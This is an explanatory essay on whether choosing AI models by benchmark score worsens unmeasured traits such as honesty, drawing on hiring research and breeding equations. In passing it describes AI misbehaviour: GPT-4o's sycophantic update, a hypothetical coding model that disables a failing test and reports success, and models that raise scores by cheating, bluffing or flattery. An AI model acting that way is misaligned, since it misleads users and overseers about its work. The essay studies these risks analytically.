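# Selecting AI models by benchmark score: effects on honesty, robustness and other unmeasured traits

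## Choosing an AI model by its score

Developers of AI models make many versions and release few, and users choose from dozens of models. Both groups rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems with software that runs each answer and counts those that work. The score measures part of what the chooser cares about. It usually leaves out whether the model responds "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, whether it handles oddly worded requests, and how well it works with people or other models. Traits that matter to the chooser but do not enter the score are called unmeasured traits, and it is an open question whether choosing by score predictably makes them worse. Psychologists who study hiring face a closely related question about job applicants, and much of the vocabulary below comes from them.

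### Benchmarks, leaderboards and checkpoints

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A reader who sees only the score may take it for a measure of reasoning in general. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and finds that 53% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

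A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes static leaderboards, which rank models by scores on fixed tests, from arena leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank them by users' votes on their answers.

Any one benchmark is narrow, so researchers also combine results from many benchmarks to estimate a model's capability (how well it can do tasks at its best). The research group Epoch AI uses such results to place models on a single scale. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. Combining results evens out the quirks of single tests, but it does not remove the effect of developers tuning their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this tuning can make some models look more capable than they are.

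As training changes a model's internal numbers step by step, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that they can test and, if they like it, release.

### Four points at which people choose by score

A developer first chooses within a single training run, by keeping one of several checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on example answers. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

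*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's teams choose which version of a model to ship. The model suggests edits while a programmer types. The teams take a checkpoint every 100 training steps and screen it on just 19 test cases. If step 400 looks good, they may go back and test every tenth step from 350 to 450. Promising checkpoints go on to four larger benchmarks, then to staff who use them for real work, and finally to A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one. The key measures in the A/B tests include how many suggestions users accept or dismiss and how fast suggestions appear, but none covers whether the accepted code is secure.

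During development, staff noticed that the model often wrote the right line but put it in the wrong place. Neither the benchmarks nor the A/B tests had caught this, so the teams built the small test of 19 cases from failures of that kind.

A checkpoint's score can also be a poor guide to how well the model will score after further training. *No Second Run* (2026) compares two checkpoints from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The first averaged 61.41 across benchmarks and the second 60.76. After fine-tuning, the first averaged 66.22 and the second 66.83, so a developer who had kept the higher-scoring checkpoint would have ended up with a slightly lower-scoring model.

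The developer's next choice, before release, is which variant of a finished model to ship, or whether to ship a new one at all. There can be many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company privately tested 27 on Chatbot Arena before a release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI afterward gave an unusually full account of its pre-release checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They included test sets for mathematics, coding and chat, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and small A/B tests that counted signals such as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch, and it had no launch test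 for sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, which was the only evidence anyone had about the unmeasured trait. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test set results were good and the trial users liked it, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let problems with deception, reliability and personality block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

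In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 City of Amsterdam staff about how they choose language models. Even technical staff struggled to connect benchmark scores to their own work. Interviewees said raw scores would incline them to take the top model, even if another might do the job equally well and fit the city's values better. A board of city experts could accept a model that fails to answer if it is honest about its limits, a quality most rankings don't measure. The city therefore scores factuality (whether the model answers correctly) separately from honesty (whether it acknowledges what it does not know). Across more than 30 models, Samson and colleagues found that high factuality did not imply high honesty.

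It is less clear how much leaderboards influence buyers in general. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists, of whom seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers and five had barely heard of leaderboards. Those who knew the rankings distrusted them but still used them as a rough guide. The participants were recruited largely through one university, and such a small sample cannot represent corporate purchasing departments. Their peers' recommendations may also have been based on rankings. Still, it is a simplification to say that buyers choose by score, and any single leaderboard may affect what people use less than its prominence suggests.

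The fourth choice is which methods to carry into the next generation of models, including training data, model design and settings. Developers generally test these on small, cheap models first. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to train one small model on dataset A and another on dataset B, score both, and train the large model on the dataset that scored higher. The paper found that this works better on benchmarks where the spread between different models' scores (signal) is large relative to how much one model's score varies near the end of training (noise). Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked the datasets in the same order as large ones.

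Measures can disagree at this stage too. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model designs, the recipes that did best on validation loss (the model's error in predicting text held back from training) were not those that did best on tasks. The developers chose a recipe that no other beat on both measures. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes 43 tasks for such decisions, with four benchmarks held out so that the developers could not tune their choices to them. Holding out benchmarks guards against choosing a method that works only on the development tasks, but it does little for honesty, because each held-out benchmark tests a capability the developers were already targeting.

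Some of this work is now automated. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studies "autoresearch", in which an AI agent proposes a change to training code, runs the training, and keeps the change if the metric improves. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a loop can make hundreds of decisions in a row without supervision, and that ordinary coding benchmarks don't measure how an agent behaves when the score is an imperfect proxy for the goal. Every model built on that code inherits the changes the loop keeps, so if a change raises the score but lowers honesty, it lowers the honesty of all the next candidates, including those that aren't selected.

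### Twenty candidate models

An invented example makes the statistical terms easier to follow. A software company has twenty candidate models, such as the checkpoints saved every 100 steps in a 2,000-step training run. It tests each model on a coding benchmark, and the scores range from 51 to 69, with an average of 60. Each model also has an honesty level, which is the number of times it admits it can't answer when given 100 questions it can't answer. The company never sees these levels, which average 70.

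The standard deviation measures how widely the models' scores spread around their average. It is calculated by squaring each model's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. In this example, it is 5 points for coding and 10 for honesty. If the scores follow the usual bell shape, about two thirds of the models score between 55 and 65 in coding.

Correlation describes how two qualities go together across the pool. Write z for a model's coding score and w for its honesty, each counted in standard deviations above or below average. The correlation is the average of the products:

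r = (z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₂₀w₂₀) / 20

A model with 65 in coding and 60 in honesty has z = +1 and w = −1, so it adds −1 to the sum. The result, r, always lies between −1 and +1. If r = −0.3 and a model is one standard deviation above average in coding, the best straight-line prediction of its honesty is 0.3 standard deviations below average, or 67 instead of 70. Individual models would vary widely around that prediction, because coding would account for only 9% of the variation in honesty (the square of 0.3).

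In hiring terms, the coding score is a predictor, the test the company uses to select a model. The criterion is the later outcome that the test is meant to forecast. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) gives performance appraisals and peer reviews as examples for employees. For the twenty models, the criterion might be the share of their bug fixes that the company's engineers accept over six months.

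Validity is how well a score supports the use someone makes of it. Shepard (2016), quoting the professional standards for testing, stresses that interpretation and use belong together, so a test is valid or invalid only for a particular purpose. In hiring, researchers usually express validity as the correlation between predictor and criterion. If the coding score correlates at 0.5 with accepted fixes, that is its validity for choosing a model to fix bugs. The correlation does not establish the score's validity for choosing a model to answer customers' questions, where admitting ignorance matters more. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the American professional society for personnel psychologists, warns that a predictor may improve outcomes in one part of an organisation and harm them in another.

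Reliability is the consistency of scores. The *Assessment Glossary* from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) defines it by whether the same applicants get similar scores when they retake a test or take an equivalent one. Numerically, it is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. The coding scores have a standard deviation of 5, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 25. If real differences in ability contribute 16 of that and chance contributes 9, the reliability is 16/25, or 0.64. Such chance variation is easy to find in real scores. Heineman and colleagues saw small models' results on one science benchmark range over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

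The selection ratio is the share of candidates chosen, here one in twenty, or 0.05. Because the company is choosing only one model, its choice depends almost entirely on the score, and any side effects of choosing by score can be at their largest. If it needed eighteen of the twenty, the score would have little effect on what it got.

### Worse than what?

Suppose the company chooses the model that scored 69 in coding, and its actual honesty level is 72. Whether choosing by score made honesty worse depends on what the model is compared with. The pool's average honesty is 70, so the model is two points more honest than a random pick would be on average. But if the runner-up scored 68 in coding and 78 in honesty, the company gave up six points of honesty for one point of coding. The developer might also have given the chosen model a final round of training that rewarded passing tests. If the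 model would have reached 66 in coding and 80 in honesty without that training, it is eight points less honest than it would have been.

These comparisons are useful to different people. The pool's average matters to anyone asking whether selection by score is harmful as a general practice, while a buyer choosing between two models needs the runner-up. A comparison with the same model trained differently matters most to developers, who can change the training. It is also the hardest to make, because leaderboards include only models that someone has trained.

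Whether selecting by score looks worthwhile can depend on the baseline, even when the trait in question is measured. Chang and colleagues tested picking a checkpoint by its accuracy on validation questions. In 60 runs on mathematics, this rule beat picking by validation loss by 0.71 percentage points on new questions. It beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35.

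The claim that selecting models by score predictably lowers honesty is about averages over many choices, so one unlucky purchase would not show it. It differs from the claims that honesty and score correlate negatively among the chosen models and that a model earned its score by dishonest means. Any of the three can be true while the others are false.

Choosing a model by its score could lead to one that is worse in other traits, or appears to be, in four ways. If honesty tends to rise or fall with coding ability across the pool, choosing the best coder will tend to raise or lower honesty too. Luck contributes to the top score, so the winner may be no better at coding than a more honest model ranked just below it. Among models that have already passed a selection, better coders may appear less honest even when coding ability and honesty are unrelated in the full pool. And a model may get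 part of its score by cheating, guessing or flattery, in which case choosing the highest score favours the conduct the chooser wanted to avoid.

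## What tests of job applicants predict and what they miss

The evidence on whether other traits rise or fall with a score is recent for AI models but much older for people. Psychologists have spent about a century testing job applicants and comparing their scores with what they later did at work.

### Validating a test against the job

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a reasoning test picks out good clerks. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to find out. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, the employer hires some of them, and researchers compare their scores with their later job performance. In a concurrent study, current clerks take the test, and researchers compare their scores with their present performance. About 80% of the studies in the large reviews are concurrent. In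 both designs, the correlation between scores and performance is the test's validity for that job.

One workplace rarely has enough clerks for a precise answer, so researchers pool many studies in a meta-analysis. As SIOP explains, they also correct the correlations before averaging them, because the raw figures run too low. One reason is that supervisors' ratings are a noisy measure of performance, and noise weakens any correlation. To undo this, researchers divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

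corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

If the observed correlation is 0.22 and the reliability is 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.22 divided by the square root of 0.52, or about 0.31. Sackett and colleagues give the same value for the correlation between tests of general mental ability (roughly, intelligence) and overall job performance. A widely cited 1998 review had put it at 0.51.

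Gottfredson's *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (1991) points out that a set of tests may predict its criterion very well and still do the organisation little good if the criterion is the wrong one. People who do the same job often disagree about what doing it well consists of, and researchers have tended to use whatever measure was easiest to get. The US military, for example, validated its entrance tests against grades in training. Grades depend on verbal and academic skill, which many military jobs may require less of than the courses do. Gottfredson suggests that tests validated against actual work might have shown more recruits to be qualified. When the services did set out to measure work directly, they developed at least 16 kinds of measure, including work samples, computer simulations and several types of rating.

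Civilian research has almost always measured job performance by supervisors' ratings. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, a sceptical review, lists influences on these ratings that have little to do with the work, including the worker's height and facial attractiveness. Objective measures are flawed too. A salesperson's sales total depends partly on the territory and leaves out whatever the salesperson did for colleagues.

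### Task performance, citizenship and misconduct

Psychologists now usually divide job performance into parts, and *Peak Performance* (Mahar, 2021) reviews the three that most researchers use. Task performance is how well someone does the duties of the job. Citizenship behaviour is useful conduct that the job doesn't strictly require, such as helping a colleague or volunteering for extra work. Counterproductive behaviour is intentional conduct that harms the organisation or the people in it, from an occasional unjustified absence to large-scale embezzlement.

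A programmer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For a coding model, task performance would roughly correspond to fixing the bug, citizenship to warning the user about a second bug that nobody asked about, and counterproductive behavior to disabling a failing test and then reporting success. A benchmark that counts working programs measures only the first and may reward the third.

*Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* brings together the pooled correlations between the parts of job performance. Task performance and citizenship correlate at 0.74, so people rated as good at their tasks are usually rated as helpful too. Some of that may be a halo effect, in which a supervisor who admires someone's work rates them higher on everything else. Citizenship and counterproductive behaviour correlate at −0.22. Task performance and counterproductive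 behaviour correlate at only 0.06, so knowing how well people do their tasks gives an employer almost no information about whether they steal or lie.

### What ability tests predict outside the task

For decades, the evidence for ability tests came mostly from measures of task performance or from overall ratings. Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, pooled studies of the other two parts of job performance, citizenship and counterproductive behaviour. The corrected correlation of ability with citizenship was 0.23 across 43 samples, while its correlation with counterproductive behaviour was effectively zero (−0.02 across 35 samples).

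The second result surprised Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues, who had expected abler workers to foresee the consequences of misconduct and so avoid it. Criminologists do find more offending among people of lower ability. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, suggests one reason workplace studies differ is that the people most prone to trouble may never get a steady job, and so are missing from the data.

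The result also depends on who reports the misconduct. When the researchers counted only reports by supervisors and other people, and not workers' reports about themselves, abler workers did appear to misbehave less. Fradera thinks they misbehave as much as anyone but that others notice it less. The halo effect could produce the same pattern, and so could less able workers being franker about themselves. The pooled figures can't separate these explanations. But if Fradera is right, hiring abler workers reduces recorded misconduct more than actual misconduct, and an employer who checked the records would think the policy had worked.

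Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues also compared ability with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ability was much more important than the five traits together for task performance, about equally important for citizenship, and far less important for counterproductive behaviour.

An employer who hires on ability alone also selects for any personality traits that correlate with it. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), the largest collection of evidence on these correlations, covers 79 personality traits and 97 cognitive abilities, with data from millions of people. Neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety, low mood and volatile emotion, has a corrected correlation of −0.08 with general mental ability, based on 571 samples and 403,087 people. Among its narrower components, the correlation is −0.18 for depression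 and −0.07 for anxiety. Researchers have long known that openness correlates positively with ability, and the collection adds links with parts of extraversion and conscientiousness.

With that many people the averages are precise, but they are small. The correlation for neuroticism also varies between settings. Stanek and Ones estimate that it lies between −0.20 and +0.04 in the middle 80% of settings. An employer with an unusual pool of applicants could therefore find no relation, or one more than twice as strong as the average.

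### Hiring on ability alone

Suppose an employer uses only an ability test, and the people hired are on average one standard deviation above the applicants in ability. The corrected correlations then give the expected changes in other traits and behaviours. Average citizenship would be 0.23 standard deviations higher, which puts the typical hire ahead of about 59% of applicants instead of 50%. Counterproductive behaviour would be 0.02 standard deviations lower, and neuroticism 0.08 lower. These figures slightly overstate the changes because they assume that the employer observes ability itself, while a real test measures it with some error.

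The human evidence gives little support to the fear that hiring people for ability makes a workforce less honest. If 5% of applicants would steal, about 5% of the people hired would too, so hiring for ability protects the employer from theft about as well as hiring at random.

Selecting on test scores alone does lose something compared with a better policy. Among applicants with nearly equal scores, some will be more agreeable and conscientious than others, and the correlations suggest those people would cause less trouble. An employer who always takes the top score passes them over for the sake of a point or two. This is the runner-up comparison from the example of the twenty models, and its result here differs from the comparison with the pool's average. Selecting on ability did not make conduct worse than the pool's, but the employer could have used the same choice to get better conduct.

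An average correlation near zero could also mean that ability has opposite effects in different people. It might make a dishonest worker better at cheating and an honest one more careful. Some psychologists have suggested this kind of interaction as a question for research, but the pooled correlations don't test it.

### What people can do and what they usually do

The tests discussed so far have another limitation, even for predicting how well applicants will do the task itself. Ability tests show how well people can do at their best, but employers pay mostly for what people do from day to day. In 1960 the psychologist Lee Cronbach drew this distinction between tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance.

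In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this distinction to job performance in a study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance using electronic registers, which recorded how fast each cashier processed goods over weeks of ordinary shifts. To measure maximum performance, they asked the same cashiers to do their best and timed them on standard trolleys of groceries. The two measures correlated only weakly, so a manager who promoted the fastest cashiers in the timed trial would have missed many of those who were fastest in a normal week.

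Later research has found a somewhat stronger but still moderate relation between typical and maximum performance. Pooled across studies, the corrected correlation is about 0.42, so either kind of performance accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in the other.

Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* sets out the explanation that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed. In a maximum-performance situation, people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to try hard, and can keep it up because the trial is short. Nearly everyone then makes a full effort, so the remaining differences are mostly in ability. Over an ordinary month, people choose how hard to work and for how long, and those choices differ from person to person.

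Klehe and Anderson tested this on 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer hardware on two retailers' websites. The task was deliberately dull, and eight other volunteers quit. In the maximum condition, the students tried harder, and their results depended less on differences in effort and more on differences in knowledge and skill, as expected from the theory.

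The distinction between typical and maximum performance also applies to teamwork. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, studied 167 business students whose classmates anonymously rated them as team players, once for the whole first term and once for an intense five-day period. Tests of knowledge and skill predicted both ratings. Measures of motivation, taken from interviews about what the students had done in the past and would do in future situations, predicted only the rating for the whole term. An employer who wants to know who will still be a good teammate after several months therefore needs to measure motivation as well as ability.

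The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Sackett himself complained in 2007 that few studies had measured typical and maximum performance in the same way and at the same time. If a supervisor rates one and a stopwatch measures the other, a low correlation may reflect the difference in method. Mahar goes further, judging that the literature doesn't support the two concepts at all. That seems too strong given the price-search experiment, which used the same task throughout. But the experiment's 90-minute laboratory session is a poor substitute for a year of work.

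A benchmark is more like the timed trolley test than an ordinary shift. Its tasks are short and clearly stated, and a developer can allow the model more computing time per question than paying users will get. Models don't get bored, so the psychologists' explanation, based on motivation, may not apply to them. The measurement problem remains, because whether a model admits ignorance on a set of test questions may predict only moderately well whether it will do so in the middle of a long and confusing job.

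### Promoting the best salespeople

In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed, half as a joke, that organisations promote people who are good at their jobs until they reach jobs they are bad at. Economists call this the Peter Principle. Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle Tested* (2019) explains that sales is a good place to look for it because promoting the best salesperson seems natural, even though selling and managing require different skills.

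*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) used sales records from 131 American firms. The records covered 38,843 workers, of whom the firms promoted 1,553 to manager, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019). The researchers could see each worker's sales before any promotion, and they measured how well new managers managed by how their subordinates' sales changed.

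Better sellers were more likely to be promoted but did worse as managers. If one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, that manager's subordinates each sold about 7.5% less. The firms gave too little weight to better predictors of good management in their own records, such as experience of sharing sales with colleagues. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* reports that an earlier version of the study, with a larger sample of 214 firms, reached the same conclusion.

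This is the human evidence that most closely fits the worry about benchmarks. Sales are an objective score, and firms actually used them to choose people. The people chosen then did a different job, where researchers could measure their performance by other people's sales rather than a supervisor's opinion. In the studies of ability tests, the untested qualities were unrelated to the score or slightly better among high scorers, but here they were worse, which hurt the firms.

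The researchers could observe management only in people whom firms had promoted, and this selection could itself produce a negative relation. Suppose a firm promotes workers on a mixture of sales and apparent talent for managing. An outstanding seller can then be promoted with modest managerial talent, but a mediocre seller needs to show much more. Among those promoted, the best sellers will be the weaker managers, even if selling and managing are unrelated across the whole workforce. Kling's *The Economics of the Peter Principle* quotes the draft abstract, which says that the negative relation remains after the researchers account for selection into promotion. Any such adjustment still requires assumptions about how well the workers who stayed in sales would have managed.

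Even if selection produced the whole pattern, the pattern would count against the firms' promotion rule. A firm that cared only about management would require the same managerial promise from everyone, whatever their sales. If top sellers turn out to be worse managers than the other people promoted, the firm must have accepted less promise from them. This supports the claim that many firms could have promoted someone who would have managed better. It does not establish that the promoted sellers were worse managers than a randomly chosen salesperson would have been, and it is even weaker evidence that selling well makes people manage badly.

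Another possible explanation is that firms use promotion as a reward. If the best seller gets the manager's job, everyone else has a reason to sell more, and the extra sales may outweigh the harm done by a few poor managers. Critics answer that a firm can reward sales with commission and choose managers for their ability to manage. Benson and colleagues could not rule out the reward explanation, and some of their results support it. Firms gave sales less weight in promotions where they already paid strongly for performance and so had less need of promotion as a reward. They also gave sales less weight when the manager's job carried more responsibility, so they seem to have known that promoting the best sellers could produce poor managers.

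Firms may also have sent their star sellers to manage the most difficult teams. Comparing the same subordinates before and after a new manager arrives removes some of this problem, but it would not account for a team whose market was already about to decline.

The prize explanation doesn't apply directly to choosing a checkpoint, because a saved copy of a model doesn't work harder in the hope of being released. A company that picks a checkpoint by coding score and then uses it for customer service gets no extra effort from the checkpoints it rejected. The people who build models do compete for places on leaderboards, though, and a company might decide that this competition is worth an occasional bad choice.

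### Where workers and models differ

Job applicants are nearly independent draws from a population. They grew up in different homes, and an employer who discovers that one is a thief learns little about the next. Models are much more closely related. Two checkpoints from the same run share nearly all their training, and models from rival companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods.

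A correlation across models is weaker evidence than the same correlation across people, because models from the same developer are not independent cases. If 30 models come from five developers, and the developers whose models code best also train hardest for honesty, coding and honesty will correlate positively across the 30 models. But that correlation reflects the policies of only five companies, so a statistical test that treats the models as 30 separate cases will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

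The relation between ability and other traits is also easier to change in models than in people. Ability and personality are fairly stable in adults, and Sackett and colleagues contrast them with job knowledge and work skills, which people can improve by study and practice. Nobody can retrain a workforce to change how ability correlates with neuroticism, but a developer can do something similar with models by adding a round of training that rewards admitting ignorance. The next generation of models may then show a different correlation from the last.

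Developers also keep changing a model after testing it, whereas a job applicant usually changes little in the few months after an interview. A buyer may receive an updated model under the same name, as ChatGPT users did in April 2025 when GPT-4o became sycophantic. A validation study of the earlier version then describes a model that is no longer sold.

An employer who hires 50 people on ability gets 50 different levels of honesty, and the differences largely average out. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of honesty among models was 10 points. If people varied as much, and honesty had nothing to do with the score, the average honesty of 50 hires would usually fall within about 1.4 points of the applicants' average (10 divided by the square root of 50). A company that gives one model to 50 departments gets the same level of honesty in all of them, and that level could easily be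 10 points below the average for models, so an average correlation of zero between score and honesty is much less reassuring for the company than for the employer.

The company can test models on ordinary work more extensively than it can test job applicants, whom it can't watch for six months before deciding. It can give all twenty models the same thousand ordinary jobs, with no memory carried from one job to the next, and count how often each model admits that it is stuck.

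## How an unmeasured trait moves when only the score is selected

The expected effects of hiring on ability alone came from multiplying a correlation by how far the people hired stood above the average applicant in ability. The same calculation works for AI models, using the correlation between score and trait in the pool and the strength of the selection.

### Correlation times selection intensity

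Take the twenty candidate models again, with coding score z and honesty w in standard deviations, as before. Suppose the two are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud around a straight line. A model's honesty then splits into a part that follows its score and a part that doesn't:

w = ρz + e

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation in the pool, and e is everything about honesty that the score doesn't predict. At every score, high or low, e averages zero. If the company chooses by score alone, e still averages zero among the models it chooses, and only the first term moves:

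average shift in w = ρ × i

The selection intensity, i, is the average z of the chosen models. If the company keeps every model above a cut-off t in a large pool, then

i = φ(t) / p

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off and p is the share of models above it. (The formula comes from averaging z over the upper tail, since zφ(z) summed from t upwards equals φ(t).) For the top 5%, the cut-off is 1.645 and the curve's height there is 0.103, so i = 0.103/0.05, or about 2.06.

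A company that wants one model takes the best of N. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for any rank in a sample, which for the top rank becomes

i = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x. The integral weighs each possible top score by the chance that one model reaches it and all the others fall short. For the best of 20 it comes to 1.87. That is a little less than for the top 5% of a large pool, because a pool of only twenty sometimes contains no outstanding model.

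| Selection | Intensity | Shift if ρ = 0.3 | Shift if ρ = 0 | Shift if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | +0.17 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Best of 20 | 1.87 | +0.56 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Top 5% of a large pool | 2.06 | +0.62 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 | 0 | −0.65 |

Selection alone therefore lowers a trait's average only if the trait correlates negatively with the score in the pool. With no correlation, even picking the top scorer of a thousand models doesn't change average honesty. Selection intensity also grows slowly with the number of candidates, and less than doubles between 20 and 1,000.

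If the correlation between score and honesty is ρ = −0.2, the top scorer among twenty candidates would be less honest than the pool's average about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. The result requires only a linear relation between score and trait, not perfect normal distributions. The relation could stop being linear at the very top if the highest scores come from cheating.

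### What noise in the score does

Now suppose ρ describes honesty and true coding ability, while the company sees only a noisy score. If the noise has nothing to do with honesty, it dilutes the relation:

average shift in w = ρ × √reliability × i

The coding benchmark in the example had a reliability of 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. With ρ = −0.3, picking the best of twenty models lowers honesty by 0.45 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, compared with 5.6 points if the score were perfectly reliable. But the noise also multiplies the gain in true coding ability by 0.8, so honesty falls by the same amount per unit of ability gained as it would with a perfectly reliable score.

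*Target Population of Environments for Wheat Breeding in India* estimates a genetic correlation from the observed one by dividing the observed correlation by the square roots of both heritabilities. Personnel psychologists use a similar method to correct a test's validity for unreliable ratings.

Unlike noise in the benchmark, noise in the honesty test doesn't change how much selection lowers honesty, because the company isn't selecting on that test. If the honesty test's reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of −0.3 between benchmark score and honesty will be measured as about −0.21, but honesty will still fall by the amount that −0.3 implies. Anyone who estimates the drop from the measured correlation will underestimate it.

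### Why the correlation depends on the pool

The value of ρ for coding and honesty depends on which models are compared. Models from different developers vary in size, data, budget and how much honesty training they received, while the last checkpoints of a single run differ mostly by a little extra training and chance.

Evidence on the luck comes from Heineman and colleagues, who trained twenty small models that differed only in their random starting values or in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these models also tended to vary more across the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect match). A score is therefore likely to be much less reliable within a pool of late checkpoints than across developers, and any shift in honesty will be smaller, whatever its direction. Low reliability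 would also help explain why picking the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy barely beat keeping the last one in the mathematics fine-tuning runs described earlier.

The underlying relation can differ too. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, start from a common finding about classifiers: across models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data rise together along one line. Partway through fine-tuning, models that had been pre-trained on large datasets did better on unfamiliar data than this line predicts. By the end of training that advantage had gone. A buyer comparing finished models would see robustness rising with the score, while a developer who kept the last checkpoint would be giving up some extra robustness. (Accuracy on unfamiliar data might still have risen in absolute terms.)

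A single training run can also affect two kinds of robustness differently. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning harmed resistance to inputs deliberately altered to fool the model more than it harmed performance on naturally different images, such as clip art.

The correlation between score and honesty can even change sign within a training run. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. Bluffing crowds out honest attempts, but those attempts also improve with practice. In one logic task, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. When the model's initial success rate was too low, honesty collapsed and did not recover. If the score rises throughout a run in which honesty recovers, it will correlate negatively with honesty across checkpoints from the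 decline and positively across those from the recovery.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training improved models' ability to refuse unanswerable questions. In one model, the hallucination rate dropped quickly and levelled off before accuracy began to climb, so choosing the most accurate of that run's later checkpoints would neither raise nor lower the hallucination rate much.

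Mixing models from before and after a stage of training can also produce a negative correlation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and training on human feedback often make a model more accurate but worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy less well. In a pool containing both versions of several models, the more accurate models would tend to be worse calibrated, even if accuracy and calibration were unrelated among the finished models alone.

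Whether a trait appears to improve or worsen sometimes depends on the test used to measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. The fine-tuned model scored as much less harmful than the original on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another.

### Selecting generation after generation

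A developer who keeps the best model, builds new candidates from its data, code and settings, and then selects again is doing roughly what a cattle breeder does. Breeders predict the result with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, distinguishes two changes in a trait's average. S is how far the chosen parents' average lies above their own generation's, and R is how far the next generation's average moves. The heritability, h², is the fraction of S that carries over to the next generation.

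For a second trait, y, that nobody selects, Orive (2018) multiplies the response in the selected trait, x, by the slope of the genetic relation between them, which is their genetic covariance divided by the genetic variance of x. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* gives the result in a form that is easier to use:

correlated response = i × hₓ × h_y × r × σ_y

Here r is the genetic correlation, hₓ and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and σ_y is the standard deviation of the second trait. If offspring inherited everything, hₓ and h_y would both be 1 and the response would be ρ × i, as in a single round of selection.

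For models, heritability would be the share of a winner's advantage that its successors keep by reusing its data and methods. That includes gains from a better training set but not from a lucky run. Suppose both heritabilities are 0.5, r is only −0.1, and the developer takes the best of twenty models each time. Honesty then falls by about 0.09 standard deviations per generation, or about one point on the example's scale, which nobody would notice. After ten generations the drop is about nine points, provided the correlation persists and each generation varies as much as the first.

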